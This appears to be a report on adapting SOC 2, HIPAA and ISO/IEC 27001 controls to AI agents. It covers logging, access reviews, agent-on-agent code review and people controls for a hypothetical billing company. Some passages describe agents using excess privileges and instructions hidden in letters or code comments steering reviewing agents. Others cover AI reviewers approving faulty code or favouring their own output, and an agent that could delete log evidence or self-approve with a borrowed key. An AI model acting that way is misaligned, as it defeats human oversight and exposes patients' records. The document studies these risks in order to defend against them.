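A common answer is to give every agent a human owner. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) recommends this, along with controls outside the agent and temporary access instead of permanent permissions. The article draws on coverage of a conference held by the identity software company SailPoint.

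The SOC 2 criteria partly support this answer. Under a point of focus for CC5.3 in the AICPA's text, management assigns responsibility and accountability for controls to managers, or other designated personnel, of the business unit where the risks lie. It does not require a responsible person for each action. Companies have long run scripts on the same basis, without tracing each scheduled run to a person who asked for it. An owner is also needed in practice, because someone has to respond when the agent goes wrong and have the power to stop it.

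Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events when an agent fails, and to distinguish "between human intent and agent execution". Recording an owner's name in a register doesn't make either possible. If Cole owns an agent that opens 6,000 records a week, she can't explain why it opened one of them unless the log records the reason. She may not have written its instructions or chosen its model either, so naming her could just give the company somebody to blame.

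The two sides are partly answering different questions. An owner is enough to establish who must respond to a problem, and no log can replace one. But an owner is not evidence that anybody authorised a particular action, and an auditor shouldn't accept the register of owners as if it were. For a script the gap hardly matters, because the code shows what the script would do. For an agent, the company needs both the owner and the record, and the owner needs enough time and authority to use the record. (Who bears legal responsibility is a separate matter, and the company does not escape it by naming Cole.)

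Ownership records go out of date. If an agent's owner leaves in June and the company keeps her name in the register until December, six months of the agent's actions will be traced to someone who no longer worked there. The log should therefore record who owned the agent on the date of each action, not who owns it at the time of the audit.

### What an adequate log contains

None of the three regimes specifies what an agent's log must contain. Based on the proposals above and the failures they address, the log could include the following for the opening of record 4471.

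| What to record | Example | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and run | billing-agent, run 7731 | Which of many copies acted |
| Versions | The model, instructions and code in use | Whether an update came before a change in behaviour |
| Requester or trigger | Cole's request, or the insurer's notice | Whether a person asked |
| Authority | Permissions, expiry time and who granted them | Whether the agent stayed within its limits |
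| Action and result | Opened record 4471; access allowed | What happened, including refused attempts |
| Inputs | References to the notes and letters it had read | Whether outside text may have steered it |
| Task number and calling agent | Claim 20588; no calling agent | How separate logs fit together |
| Human approval | None required | Who approved, and what they saw |
| Owner on that date | Cole | Who has to answer |

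The company has to store these entries where the agent cannot change or delete them. Otherwise, an agent with permission to delete old files could erase the evidence of its own mistake during routine cleanup. Comparing the agent software's log with the records system's log also helps, because an action that appears in only one of them needs explaining.

If a fuller log copies the letters and notes that the agent read, the log itself contains ePHI and needs the same protection under HIPAA as the patient's record. Logging references to the documents is safer than copying them, provided the company keeps the versions the agent read.

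Some companies also log the agent's explanation of each step, which can help an investigator find the right document quickly. But the same model writes the explanation, and it may not match what produced the action, so an auditor should treat it as a lead and rely on the recorded inputs and actions.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is working on these problems through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. Its aims include linking agents to specific users so that somebody remains accountable, linking each logged action to the non-human identity under which it was taken, and tracking where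 an agent's prompts and data came from.

The paper consists mostly of open questions: whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, how agents can log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie an action back to human authorisation. A company that can't answer these for its own agents isn't necessarily behind. The project would cover agents inside organisations and would at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not initially help a clinic identify an unknown agent on its patient portal.

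Comments closed on 2 April, and the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference session on the project. NIST had separately requested information about securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that respondents to that request broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. One respondent, the OpenID Foundation (2026), described a mismatch between the fine-grained identity controls that people and agents expect and what organisations have put in place.

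NIST's August post took a firmer position than the concept paper, concluding that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". The words "or system" allow for the run at 02:40, which no user requested. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) continued the series in October.

The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". The NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and now takes feedback continuously. It has not yet published a draft project description, which would come before the practice guide. The guide would show companies one way to build agent identity with products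 they can buy, but it would not add a requirement under SOC 2, HIPAA or ISO/IEC 27001.

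## Do periodic access reviews work for agents?

A company can log everything its billing agent does and still give it far too much access. Companies usually look for excess access through access reviews, which are periodic checks that each account still needs its permissions. These reviews work tolerably for accounts that last for months and serve a known job, but badly for agents that exist for less than an hour. Even when a reviewer finds an agent on the list, they may learn little from its permissions about what it can do.

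### An ordinary quarterly review

The billing company reviews access to its patient records system at the end of March. The steps below follow a template, Open Access Policies' *User Access Review Procedure (AC-PROC-003)*, and a vendor's guide, Accountable's *How to Conduct a Quarterly Access Review*.

1. The IT team exports a list of the system's accounts and their permissions. There are 64.
2. The team compares the list with the staff roster from human resources, looking for people who joined, changed jobs or left. Two accounts belong to people who have left.
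3. Each manager receives the accounts of their own staff and confirms that each person still needs the access. One manager notices that an engineer who moved to sales in January can still edit claims.
4. Somebody other than the manager removes the unneeded access. Accountable suggests a limit of 24 hours for privileged rights and three days for ordinary ones.
5. The IT team exports the list again to show that the permissions have gone, and keeps both lists and the managers' confirmations for the auditor.

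Periodic access reviews depend on human resources knowing when people leave, managers knowing what their staff do, and jobs changing slowly. Someone who needed patient records for a job in January will probably still need them for it in March.

### What the rules require

None of the three regimes requires a quarterly review. SOC 2 criterion CC6.2 requires a company to remove credentials "when user access is no longer authorized". CC6.3 requires it to grant, change and remove access based on "roles, responsibilities, or the system design and changes", while considering separation of duties and least privilege (giving each actor only the permissions its work needs). Periodic reviews appear in the points of focus, not in the criteria themselves, as the compliance software vendor Drata explains in its summary of the 2022 revision.

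HIPAA's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2003) include an addressable specification for procedures to "establish, document, review, and modify a user's right of access", but it sets no review interval. An agent is not a user under HIPAA, so the specification doesn't literally cover reviewing its rights, even though the company had to grant those rights under the same standard. Another addressable specification requires procedures for ending access when a workforce member's employment "or other arrangement" ends.

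The company's access policies must also be consistent with the Privacy Rule, including its minimum-necessary limit. That limit depends on the purpose of each use of patient information, but organisations mostly apply it to staff by role. They decide which classes of worker need which kinds of record, because giving a clerk a new permission for every claim would be impractical.

Control A.5.18 in ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to grant, review, change and remove access rights according to its own access policy. The company therefore chooses how often to review access, and the auditor checks that it followed that schedule. SOC 2 also lets the company choose the schedule, because the company writes its own controls.

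### The control was already weak

EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting* gives results from more than 2,000 SOC reports that supported customers' 2024 and 2025 financial audits. A deviation is a case where a control didn't work as described. Logical access, which means access through accounts and permissions, accounted for 52% of deviations in SOC 1 reports, which cover controls relevant to customers' financial statements, and 40% in SOC 2 reports.

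These figures are shares of deviations, not failure rates. Auditors test a lot of access controls, so many deviations will concern access, and EY gives no separate figure for access reviews. But it does list common problems. Managers approve the list without checking it, or don't understand what a role permits. Human resources doesn't tell IT that somebody has left. Reviewers need several lists to find every account, and they leave out service accounts.

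OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) shows that a customer may learn little about access reviews from an audit report. It covers OneMeta, a translation software company, from August to October 2024. The company reviewed access once a year and had done so in June, before that period, so the auditor did not test the review. The auditor did test the removal of access for two leavers, and OneMeta had missed its own limit of seven business days both times. The auditor still concluded that the company's controls had operated effectively overall.

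### No leaving date

An agent doesn't resign, so no employment record triggers the removal of its access. In step 2 of the quarterly review, the billing agent's account matches nobody on the roster. A careful IT team investigates unmatched accounts, but a hurried one filters them out as "system accounts" before sending the list to managers.

Agents can also start work without an access request. *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点* (三村, 2026), a Japanese guide to SOC 2 access controls, points out that an employee can connect an agent to company systems by clicking "allow" on a consent screen or pasting a key into a settings file. When the employee leaves, IT closes their account, but the agent may keep using the key.

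Recent efforts to remove access faster have focused on people. The AICPA's 2022 points of focus cover immediately restricting access for terminated remote employees and partners, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*. HHS's proposed changes to the Security Rule would require companies to end a workforce member's access within an hour of the person leaving. The proposal sets no such deadline for software, but it would close the gap in the current wording by requiring companies to review the access of "each user and technology asset". HHS doesn't expect to take final action until July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026).

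### Counting agents in a snapshot

Suppose the billing company gives each run of an agent its own identity, so that it can trace what each run did, and deletes the identity when the run ends. In a 90-day quarter it has 3,000 such agents, and each runs for 40 minutes. The quarter contains 90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 minutes, so the average number of agents in existence at any moment is:

3,000 × 40 / 129,600 ≈ 0.93

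The IT team's exported list will therefore include about one agent out of 3,000. If the runs start at random times, the list has roughly a 40% chance of including none. If the runs all happen during office hours and the team exports the list then, it will include about four. Exporting the list more often helps only a little unless the exports are very frequent.

| How often the team exports the list | Agents it can expect to find, out of 3,000 |
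|---|---|
| Once a quarter | 1 |
| Every week | 12 |
| Every day | 83 |
| Every hour | 2,000 |

Recording each identity when the system creates it would be easier and would produce a complete list. But a manager who spent two minutes on each entry would need 100 hours to review it. Nearly all of the identities would have expired by then, leaving almost no access to remove.

The company could avoid the problem by running every agent under one permanent account. The account would appear in every review, but only as one line for 3,000 runs, and the company could no longer tell the runs apart.

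### What the permissions leave out

The reviewer's list shows that the billing agent may read patient records and edit claims, but not that it also has credentials for the code repository and an email tool. TechTarget's *Best practices to conduct a user access review* explains that a company can review access system by system or employee by employee. In a system-by-system review, the managers of the records and email systems may each approve a reasonable permission without noticing that the two together let the agent send patient records to strangers.

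*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task requires them. It gives two reasons why least privilege is hard to apply. First, a conventional program does a limited set of things, so its developer can work out which permissions it needs, but a language model can do many different kinds of things. Second, the person who defines the agent's task by typing a request may know nothing about security.

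Unneeded permissions are probably more dangerous when an agent has them than when an employee does. An engineer who moved to sales may never discover that he can still edit claims, whereas an agent normally receives a description of its available tools along with the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. This isn't always harmful, but a company can't assume that an agent will leave excess access unused.

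The text an agent reads also affects how it uses its access. A scanned letter may contain an instruction to resubmit all of a patient's claims, but the access list is the same before and after the agent reads the letter. A reviewer would have to know where the agent's text comes from as well as what the agent may open.

Agents can cause harm together even if each one's permissions are correct. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company with separate agents for sales, accounting, purchasing and personnel. Every agent passed its access reviews. For nine months nobody questioned their combined actions, and in 87 cases the company paid more in sales commission than it earned on the deal. Each account needed its permissions, so a reviewer checking only for that could not have found the problem.

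### An inventory with owners

One partial remedy is an inventory with an entry for each kind of agent, rather than each run. The billing agent's entry would list its purpose, owner, model, tools, credentials and the sources of the text it reads, so that one person could see both its permissions in the records system and its email tool.

The inventory also gives human resources a role again. If Ruth Cole owns the billing agent and leaves the company, her departure can prompt the company to find a new owner or suspend the agent. A new owner may be hard to find at short notice, but suspending the agent at least forces somebody to decide what happens to it.

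Finding all the agents is harder. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend including agents that business staff have built with low-code tools, since IT may not know these agents exist. Staff won't report every agent, so the company should also check which program uses each of its service accounts, keys and consent-screen approvals. This check still won't reveal an agent that works inside an employee's session, because the agent has no credential of its own.

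Shared credentials make it harder to remove an agent's access, even when the inventory is complete. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* reports a Postman survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives, in which about three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other software. If a billing agent shares a key with a reporting script, revoking the key stops both, so the company has a reason to delay.

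### Credentials that expire with the task

Access that expires automatically is the most direct replacement for a removal step. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) says any extra rights an agent receives for an action should end as soon as the action is complete. If the billing agent's credential covers only patient 4471 and claim 20588, it can also expire when the agent resubmits the claim, or after 40 minutes if the agent never does.

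This arguably meets CC6.2 better than a quarterly review does, because access ends when the authorisation does rather than up to three months later. It also suits HIPAA's minimum-necessary limit, because the company can set the agent's access to fit the purpose of a single use. Companies already do something similar for people. EY describes vaulting tools, which hold powerful credentials and release them when somebody needs them.

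But an expiry time limits only how long access lasts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says least privilege for agents has to cover five other things:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen
- which record, recipient or amount it uses the tool on
- how much data comes back to the model
- how much authority it passes to another agent

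A credential that lasts five minutes but covers every patient is quite enough for a search through 60 files.

A person or a program also has to turn each task into a set of permissions. "Correct this rejected claim" might require the referral letter, an earlier claim or the patient's insurance history, and nobody may know which until the agent has read the notes. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent fails or keeps asking Cole for more. If software works them out from the wording of the request, a manipulated request could produce permissions broader than anyone intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that evaluations of such systems should measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* also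 finds that many fine-grained designs don't suit agents that operate a browser or a whole computer.

Credential renewal is easy to overlook. An agent whose credentials expire after 40 minutes still has permanent access if it can always get new ones. If the company retires the billing agent in June but leaves the issuing system unchanged, someone could restart the agent in September and it would immediately receive new credentials.

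### Reviewing the rules instead of the accounts

The 3,000 credentials in the example might come from only three or four rules. One rule could let the billing agent read a patient's record for up to 40 minutes if that patient has an open rejected claim. A manager can review four rules carefully in an afternoon, and deleting a rule stops all future credentials of that kind.

SOC 2 already allows this approach. BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* lists "Reviews Access Roles and Rules" under CC6.3 among the notable 2022 changes to the points of focus. The billing company could therefore describe a quarterly review of its rules as a control and would have a good answer if an auditor asked why the manager had not confirmed 3,000 accounts.

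The reviewer should also check that the system enforces the rules. One way is to request the record of a patient with no rejected claim and confirm that the system refuses. Another is to compare the number of credentials issued with the number of rejected claims. If the system issued 3,000 credentials but the company had only 2,940 rejected claims, somebody needs to explain the other 60. They may have been issued for second attempts at difficult claims, or for access the rules don't allow.

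A mistake in a rule does more damage than a mistake in one clerk's permissions because it affects every run. A manager who doesn't understand what a role permits may not understand a rule either, and can rubber-stamp four rules as easily as 64 names. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) proposes an approach that could help. The agent has a lasting role that sets its outer limits, and it receives tools within those limits for each step. The billing agent's role, for example, might never allow it to issue refunds or delete records. A manager can judge that limit without understanding the detailed rules, and the limit still holds if one of those rules is wrong.

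### Removal when the model or purpose changes

TechTarget distinguishes scheduled reviews from those triggered by an event, such as an employee changing departments. EY describes a strict version for employees, called "back-to-birthright", in which a person who changes roles keeps email and basic access but has to request permission again for every business application.

The same approach works for agents if the company decides what counts as a job change. Suppose the billing company's agent already corrects claims, and the company asks it to answer patients' questions about their bills too. Its permissions might stay the same, but it now reads messages from anyone who writes in, including people who want it to reveal somebody else's record. The company should withdraw the agent's access and have the owner justify each permission for the new purpose, because the old approval to edit claims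 was based on the agent reading only insurers' notices and clinics' files.

A change of model should also prompt an access review, because the company probably granted access after testing the old model. HIPAA supports this, since it requires companies to re-evaluate their safeguards when their operations change, and replacing the model that handles patient records seems clearly to be such a change.

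These triggers work only if the company notices the change. For a hosted model, the billing company should fix the version or, if it can't, require notice of updates in the contract. If engineers adjust the agent's instructions every week and the owner has to reapprove all its access each time, the owner will soon approve without looking. So minor wording changes can go through ordinary change control, with full removal of access reserved for a new model, purpose, tool or source of text.

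### Where the old review still works

A quarterly review suits any account that lasts longer than a quarter. That includes the reporting script's service account, the billing agent's account if it has a permanent one, and the accounts of staff who can edit access rules. The staff accounts matter more than before, since one person could give every future agent run access to every patient's records.

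A service account has no job title for the manager to check, so the review list should show its owner, its purpose, when it was last used and which permissions it used during the quarter. If an account has gone unused for 90 days and nobody can explain it, the company can disable it, wait, and delete it if nobody complains. This might break a job that runs once a year, but that is easier to fix than the misuse of a forgotten key.

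EY found that reviewers leave out service accounts, so an obvious first step would be to include them in access reviews. A small company with one agent and one permanent account would probably gain more from this than from building a system to issue credentials for each task.

When a reviewer finds excess access, somebody has to check whether it was used, as well as remove it. If the reporting script has been able to edit claims since January, somebody has to check whether the script, or anything else with its key, edited any. EY lists this check among the steps that companies fail to define or perform. HIPAA separately calls for regular review of activity records such as audit logs, and classes that specification as required rather than addressable.

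## Can one agent check another's work?

Even an agent with exactly the access it needs can write a bad code change, so companies want somebody else to approve the change before release. This is separation of duties, which means that no single actor can both carry out a task and approve it. It works among people because a dishonest engineer needs a partner to get harmful code released, and because two honest engineers seldom make the same mistake. Neither reason necessarily holds when one agent approves another's code, and the second is doubtful if both agents run on the same model.

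### Where the duty comes from

No SOC 2 criterion expressly requires a change to have a different author and approver. CC5.1 requires a company to choose controls that reduce its risks, and Dispel's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a vendor's summary, lists "addressing segregation of duties" as one consideration. CC6.3 mentions separation of duties in connection with access. CC8.1 requires approval of changes but doesn't specify who gives it. Wolf & Company tells clients that the 2022 points of focus on change management ensure that no one can approve or test their own work. EY's summary of the same revision lists only software patches and resilience as new change management points. This disagreement matters little in practice because points of focus are not requirements.

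The billing company's control is stricter than the criterion because it requires approval by an engineer other than the author. An agent is not an engineer, so the company breaks the literal wording of this control whenever a second agent approves a change. The company could replace "engineer" with "reviewer", but it would then have to explain why a second agent is a real check.

ISO/IEC 27001 more directly requires a company to separate conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility (Annex A, control A.5.3). For small companies that can't do this, the optional guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 suggests monitoring, audit trails and closer supervision instead.

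The HIPAA Security Rule does not expressly require authors and approvers to be separate. The nearest provision separates departments, requiring a clearinghouse inside a larger organisation to protect its ePHI from the rest of that organisation. A company might still conclude from its risk analysis that code handling patient records needs a separate approver.

These provisions specify who holds which duty, but none of them addresses how likely the second actor is to notice the first one's mistakes.

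### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose an insurer announces new procedure codes "effective 1 January", meaning for treatment given from that date. The billing agent misreads the notice and applies the new codes to every claim submitted from that date, including claims for treatment in December. A second agent then reviews the change using the same notice.

If each agent misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, the probability that both miss it is:

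p² + r·p(1 − p)

When r is 0, one agent's misses reveal nothing about the other's. When r is 1, they miss exactly the same faults. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. This is the equal-error case of a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive from the definition of correlation. (The author counts as the first checker here, on the assumption that it looks for faults before submitting its code.)

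If each agent misses 5% of faults (p = 5%), one agent alone would miss 50 out of 1,000. Two agents would both miss two or three of them (0.25%) if their misses were independent, but about 31 if their misses had a correlation of r = 0.6 (0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 3.1%).

The effect is larger for a fault that the first agent has already missed. An independent second agent would catch it 95% of the time, but with r = 0.6 the second agent would catch it only 38% of the time, even though it catches just as many faults overall.

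### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Several experiments have measured r for language models, mostly on tasks other than code review. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested models on hard multiple-choice questions. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and averaged 0.42 between six different models of similar quality. On 63 hard programming problems, the average correlation between 18 models was only 0.27, but all 18 failed the same five problems.

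Those five problems show why a company can't simply add a third and fourth reviewer. Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three or more fail together.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that human panels were roughly twice as independent.

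| Correlation of misses | Where it was measured | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence, for comparison | 0.25% |
| 0.27 | Different models on hard programming problems (Chen) | 1.5% |
| 0.39 | Average pair of judges (Kohli) | 2.1% |
| 0.60 | Most similar pair of judges (Kohli) | 3.1% |
| 0.80 | One model answering repeatedly (Chen) | 4.1% |

The table is only a rough guide to code review, because r varies with the task. Its figure for independent reviewers also shouldn't be taken as the human baseline, because people's errors can be correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models across 568 forecasting questions, and puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. If human code reviewers were similar, with r = 0.2, two of them would both miss 1.2% of faults, nearly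 five times the independent figure.

Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models both erred on one set of multiple-choice questions, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This is a different measure from r, so it can't go into the formula. More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Better models should therefore lower p, but they may raise r.

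In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

### AI reviewers on actual code

Results from experiments on code are more mixed, because a good reviewer can help even if it shares some of the author's mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write programs for 116 tasks, then had each model review both sets of programs. The reviewer could read and rewrite a program but not run it.

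| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude gained nothing overall from reviewing its own programs, since it repaired three and broke three. GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, so self-review can help. But GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse when it reviewed them, even though it came from a different developer. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered at least as much as its independence.

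In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one Claude model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, but still missed 65 errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also could not verify some of the same-model records.

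*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives companies reason to be cautious about letting an agent approve releases. Three recent Claude models reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a widely used web framework. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Fifty-five of the changes were wrong but had passed the project's usual tests. The best reviewer at its most thorough setting accepted 45% of these, and the worst combination of model and setting accepted 78%. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers in this way, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look bad.

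The 45% miss rate may be too high, because in 32 of the 55 cases the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. If a fifth of the 55 changes were correct, the rate would fall to about a third. Still, a 5% miss rate looks too low for faults that have already passed ordinary tests. At 45%, even two fully independent reviewers would both accept 20% of the wrong changes.

Shen and colleagues also ran the best reviewer a second time on 20 of the changes, and it gave the same verdict every time. The sample is small, but it suggests a company gains very little by asking the same model for a second approval.

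### Judging its own work

A reviewer may also be too generous to code that resembles its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models did this, including those with the weakest answers. Hiding authorship does not remove the bias, which was slightly smaller when the models were told who wrote each answer.

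*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many measurements of self-preference mix bias with quality, since a strong model is right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's. Ansari and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. But their design can't show which judge was right, and it tested ranking medical answers rather than approving code. Their results are evidence that a model is a poor sole judge of its own work, and weaker evidence about how many extra faults it would approve.

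### Separate accounts, combined powers

Separation can also fail when the author and approver accounts are different. Suppose the billing agent proposes code changes under its own account, but its configuration file also contains the release system's key. The repository blocks self-approval by comparing account names, so it would accept the agent's change if the agent used that key to approve it from the release system's account.

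The powers can also be spread over several agents, as they were at the technology company that overpaid sales commissions. According to Acciarri and Sullivan, of the accounting firm PwC, each deal that the company's sales agent closed triggered actions in three other systems. The accounting agent recorded the revenue before all the related costs were visible. The purchasing agent bought outside services, which added costs. The personnel agent raised commissions because of the same deal. The company checked for conflicting duties only within each system. Internal auditors found the losses when they happened to compare commissions with profit margins.

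The design was at fault as much as the separation of duties, since nobody had the job of checking whether a deal made money overall. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend assessing duties across the whole transaction and applying access and change controls to the software that coordinates the agents. Those controls are easy to neglect, but they matter because whoever controls that software can decide which agent checks which.

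### More changes than a person can read

If a person had to approve every change, they might have little time to review each one. Suppose agents raise the billing company's output from 1,200 changes a year to 12,000, or 48 per working day. An engineer who spends four hours a day on reviews would have five minutes for each. The repository would record the approval the same way whether the engineer glanced at the change for five minutes or read it carefully for an hour.

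There is good evidence that review is becoming a bottleneck. Shen and colleagues cite activity data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per proposed change rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. In one project, a developer submitted as many changes in three days with an agent writing them as in the previous three years without one.

The effect of this on the quality of approvals is less clear. The 91% could mean that reviewers are taking more care, or that the changes are larger or harder to follow. It doesn't measure how many faults they let through. In the nearest evidence, EY and NIST report managers and users approving access lists and permission requests without reading them. Code reviewers probably behave similarly, but the extent is a guess.

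*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues, contrary to the usual view, that coding agents supersede human inspection. But it concedes that the agents that write and review code may have the same blind spots if they come from the same model family. It also notes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, whereas a model may approve without comment. Someone who can submit code can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name. If both agents run on one model, the same hidden instructions might work on both.

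### Different models

Using a different model for the reviewer is the easiest remedy, and it probably helps a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements. Differences in the models' own error rates mattered more.

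So the billing company should choose a reviewer by its results on the company's own code, not by who developed it. It could plant 100 known faults and have both agents look for them. Suppose each agent misses 20, and 14 of those are the same faults. Independent agents would have about four misses in common. The formula gives r = (0.14 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.6. A hundred faults give only a rough estimate, but the 14 shared misses also show the engineers what kinds of fault need another check.

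### Checks that don't use a model

A deterministic check gives the same answer every time it examines the same code. Automated tests, security scanners and comparisons with a published code table usually work this way. For example, a test could take a claim submitted on 3 January for treatment on 30 December and require the old procedure code. The billing agent's change would fail this test, however convincing the agent's explanation.

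The test is independent only if whoever wrote it did not copy the agent's misreading. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), five models wrote tests for faulty programs. Tests that a model wrote after seeing the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote from the task description alone. If the billing agent writes its test after its code, it may well put the wrong date in both.

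The company should therefore keep the important tests where the billing agent cannot edit them, and have a person who knows the insurer's rules write or approve the expected results. It should also check that the tests can fail. The developer in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) recreated failures and confirmed that the corresponding tests caught them.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) goes further and argues that AI review of AI code is unreliable without a deterministic standard of correctness. That seems right for rules that people can state exactly, such as which code applies on which date. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. All the wrong changes in Shen and colleagues' sample had passed the usual tests, which is how they reached the reviewer.

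### Human approval where it matters

A person has time to read changes properly if there are few of them. If 5% of the billing company's 12,000 changes are consequential, its engineers have 600 to read, or two or three a day. The engineer with four hours can then spend well over an hour on each.

The company has to define "consequential" in advance, and the agent should not decide which changes qualify. A simple rule based on files works fairly well. A person must approve any change to:

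- the procedure code tables and the rules for applying them
- code that opens patient records or sends them outside the company
- the tests, and the reviewing agent's instructions
- access rules and the release process

Any such list will miss some dangerous changes. An engineer should also read a random sample of the changes that aren't on the list, perhaps one a day, and widen the list after finding a serious fault.

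CC8.1 leaves room for this arrangement, but the company can no longer describe its control as approval of every change by an engineer. The description has to state which changes a person approves and what checks the others receive. (What evidence an auditor would need is a separate question.)

### Separate owners and credentials

Giving the two agents separate owners does nothing to stop them making the same mistake. What it can restore is the need for a partner in fraud. If Ruth Cole controls both the billing agent and its reviewer, she can instruct one to write harmful code and the other to approve it, with nobody's help. An engineering manager should therefore own the reviewer, and Cole should not be able to change its instructions, model or credentials. (Whether the agents themselves can have a motive belongs with the rules on intent.)

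The reviewer needs permission to read and approve code but not to write it. The billing agent should not have access to any account that can approve or release. The company also has to check the coordinating software, because an administrator who can reassign both agents' roles could undo the separation.

With these checks in place, the procedure code change would first go through the tests, which would reject it if someone had written a test for the December treatment. If nobody had, the reviewing agent might or might not notice the wrong date. An engineer would read the change in either case because it affects the code tables, preferably with the insurer's notice at hand and help from someone on the billing team who knows what "effective 1 January" means.

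## What replaces training, screening and discipline for an agent?

The billing company checked the references of the engineer who reviews the agent's code changes, trained him, had him sign its security policy and warned him that he could lose his job for breaking it. It did none of this for the billing agent, and none of the three regimes requires it to, since these duties concern people. But each of these controls served a purpose, and the company still needs to achieve that purpose for the work the agent has taken over.

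### What the people controls do

Training tells staff what the rules are. A signed attestation, such as "I have read this policy and will follow it", gives the company proof that it informed the employee. Screening helps an employer predict how someone will behave, usually from their past behavior. Sanctions deter people from breaking rules.

| Job | Control for staff | Main provisions | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
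|---|---|---|---|
| Give knowledge | Training | SOC 2 CC1.4; HIPAA 164.308(a)(5) and 164.530(b); ISO 7.2, 7.3 and A.6.3 | Written instructions, supplied on every run |
| Prove notice | Signed policy or agreement | SOC 2 CC1.1; ISO A.6.2 and A.6.6 | A saved copy of the instructions |
| Predict conduct | Screening | SOC 2 CC1.4; HIPAA 164.308(a)(3); ISO A.6.1 | Tests before release |
| Deter breaches | Sanctions | SOC 2 CC1.1 and CC1.5; HIPAA 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(C) and 164.530(e); ISO A.6.4 | None, though the company can correct or withdraw the agent |

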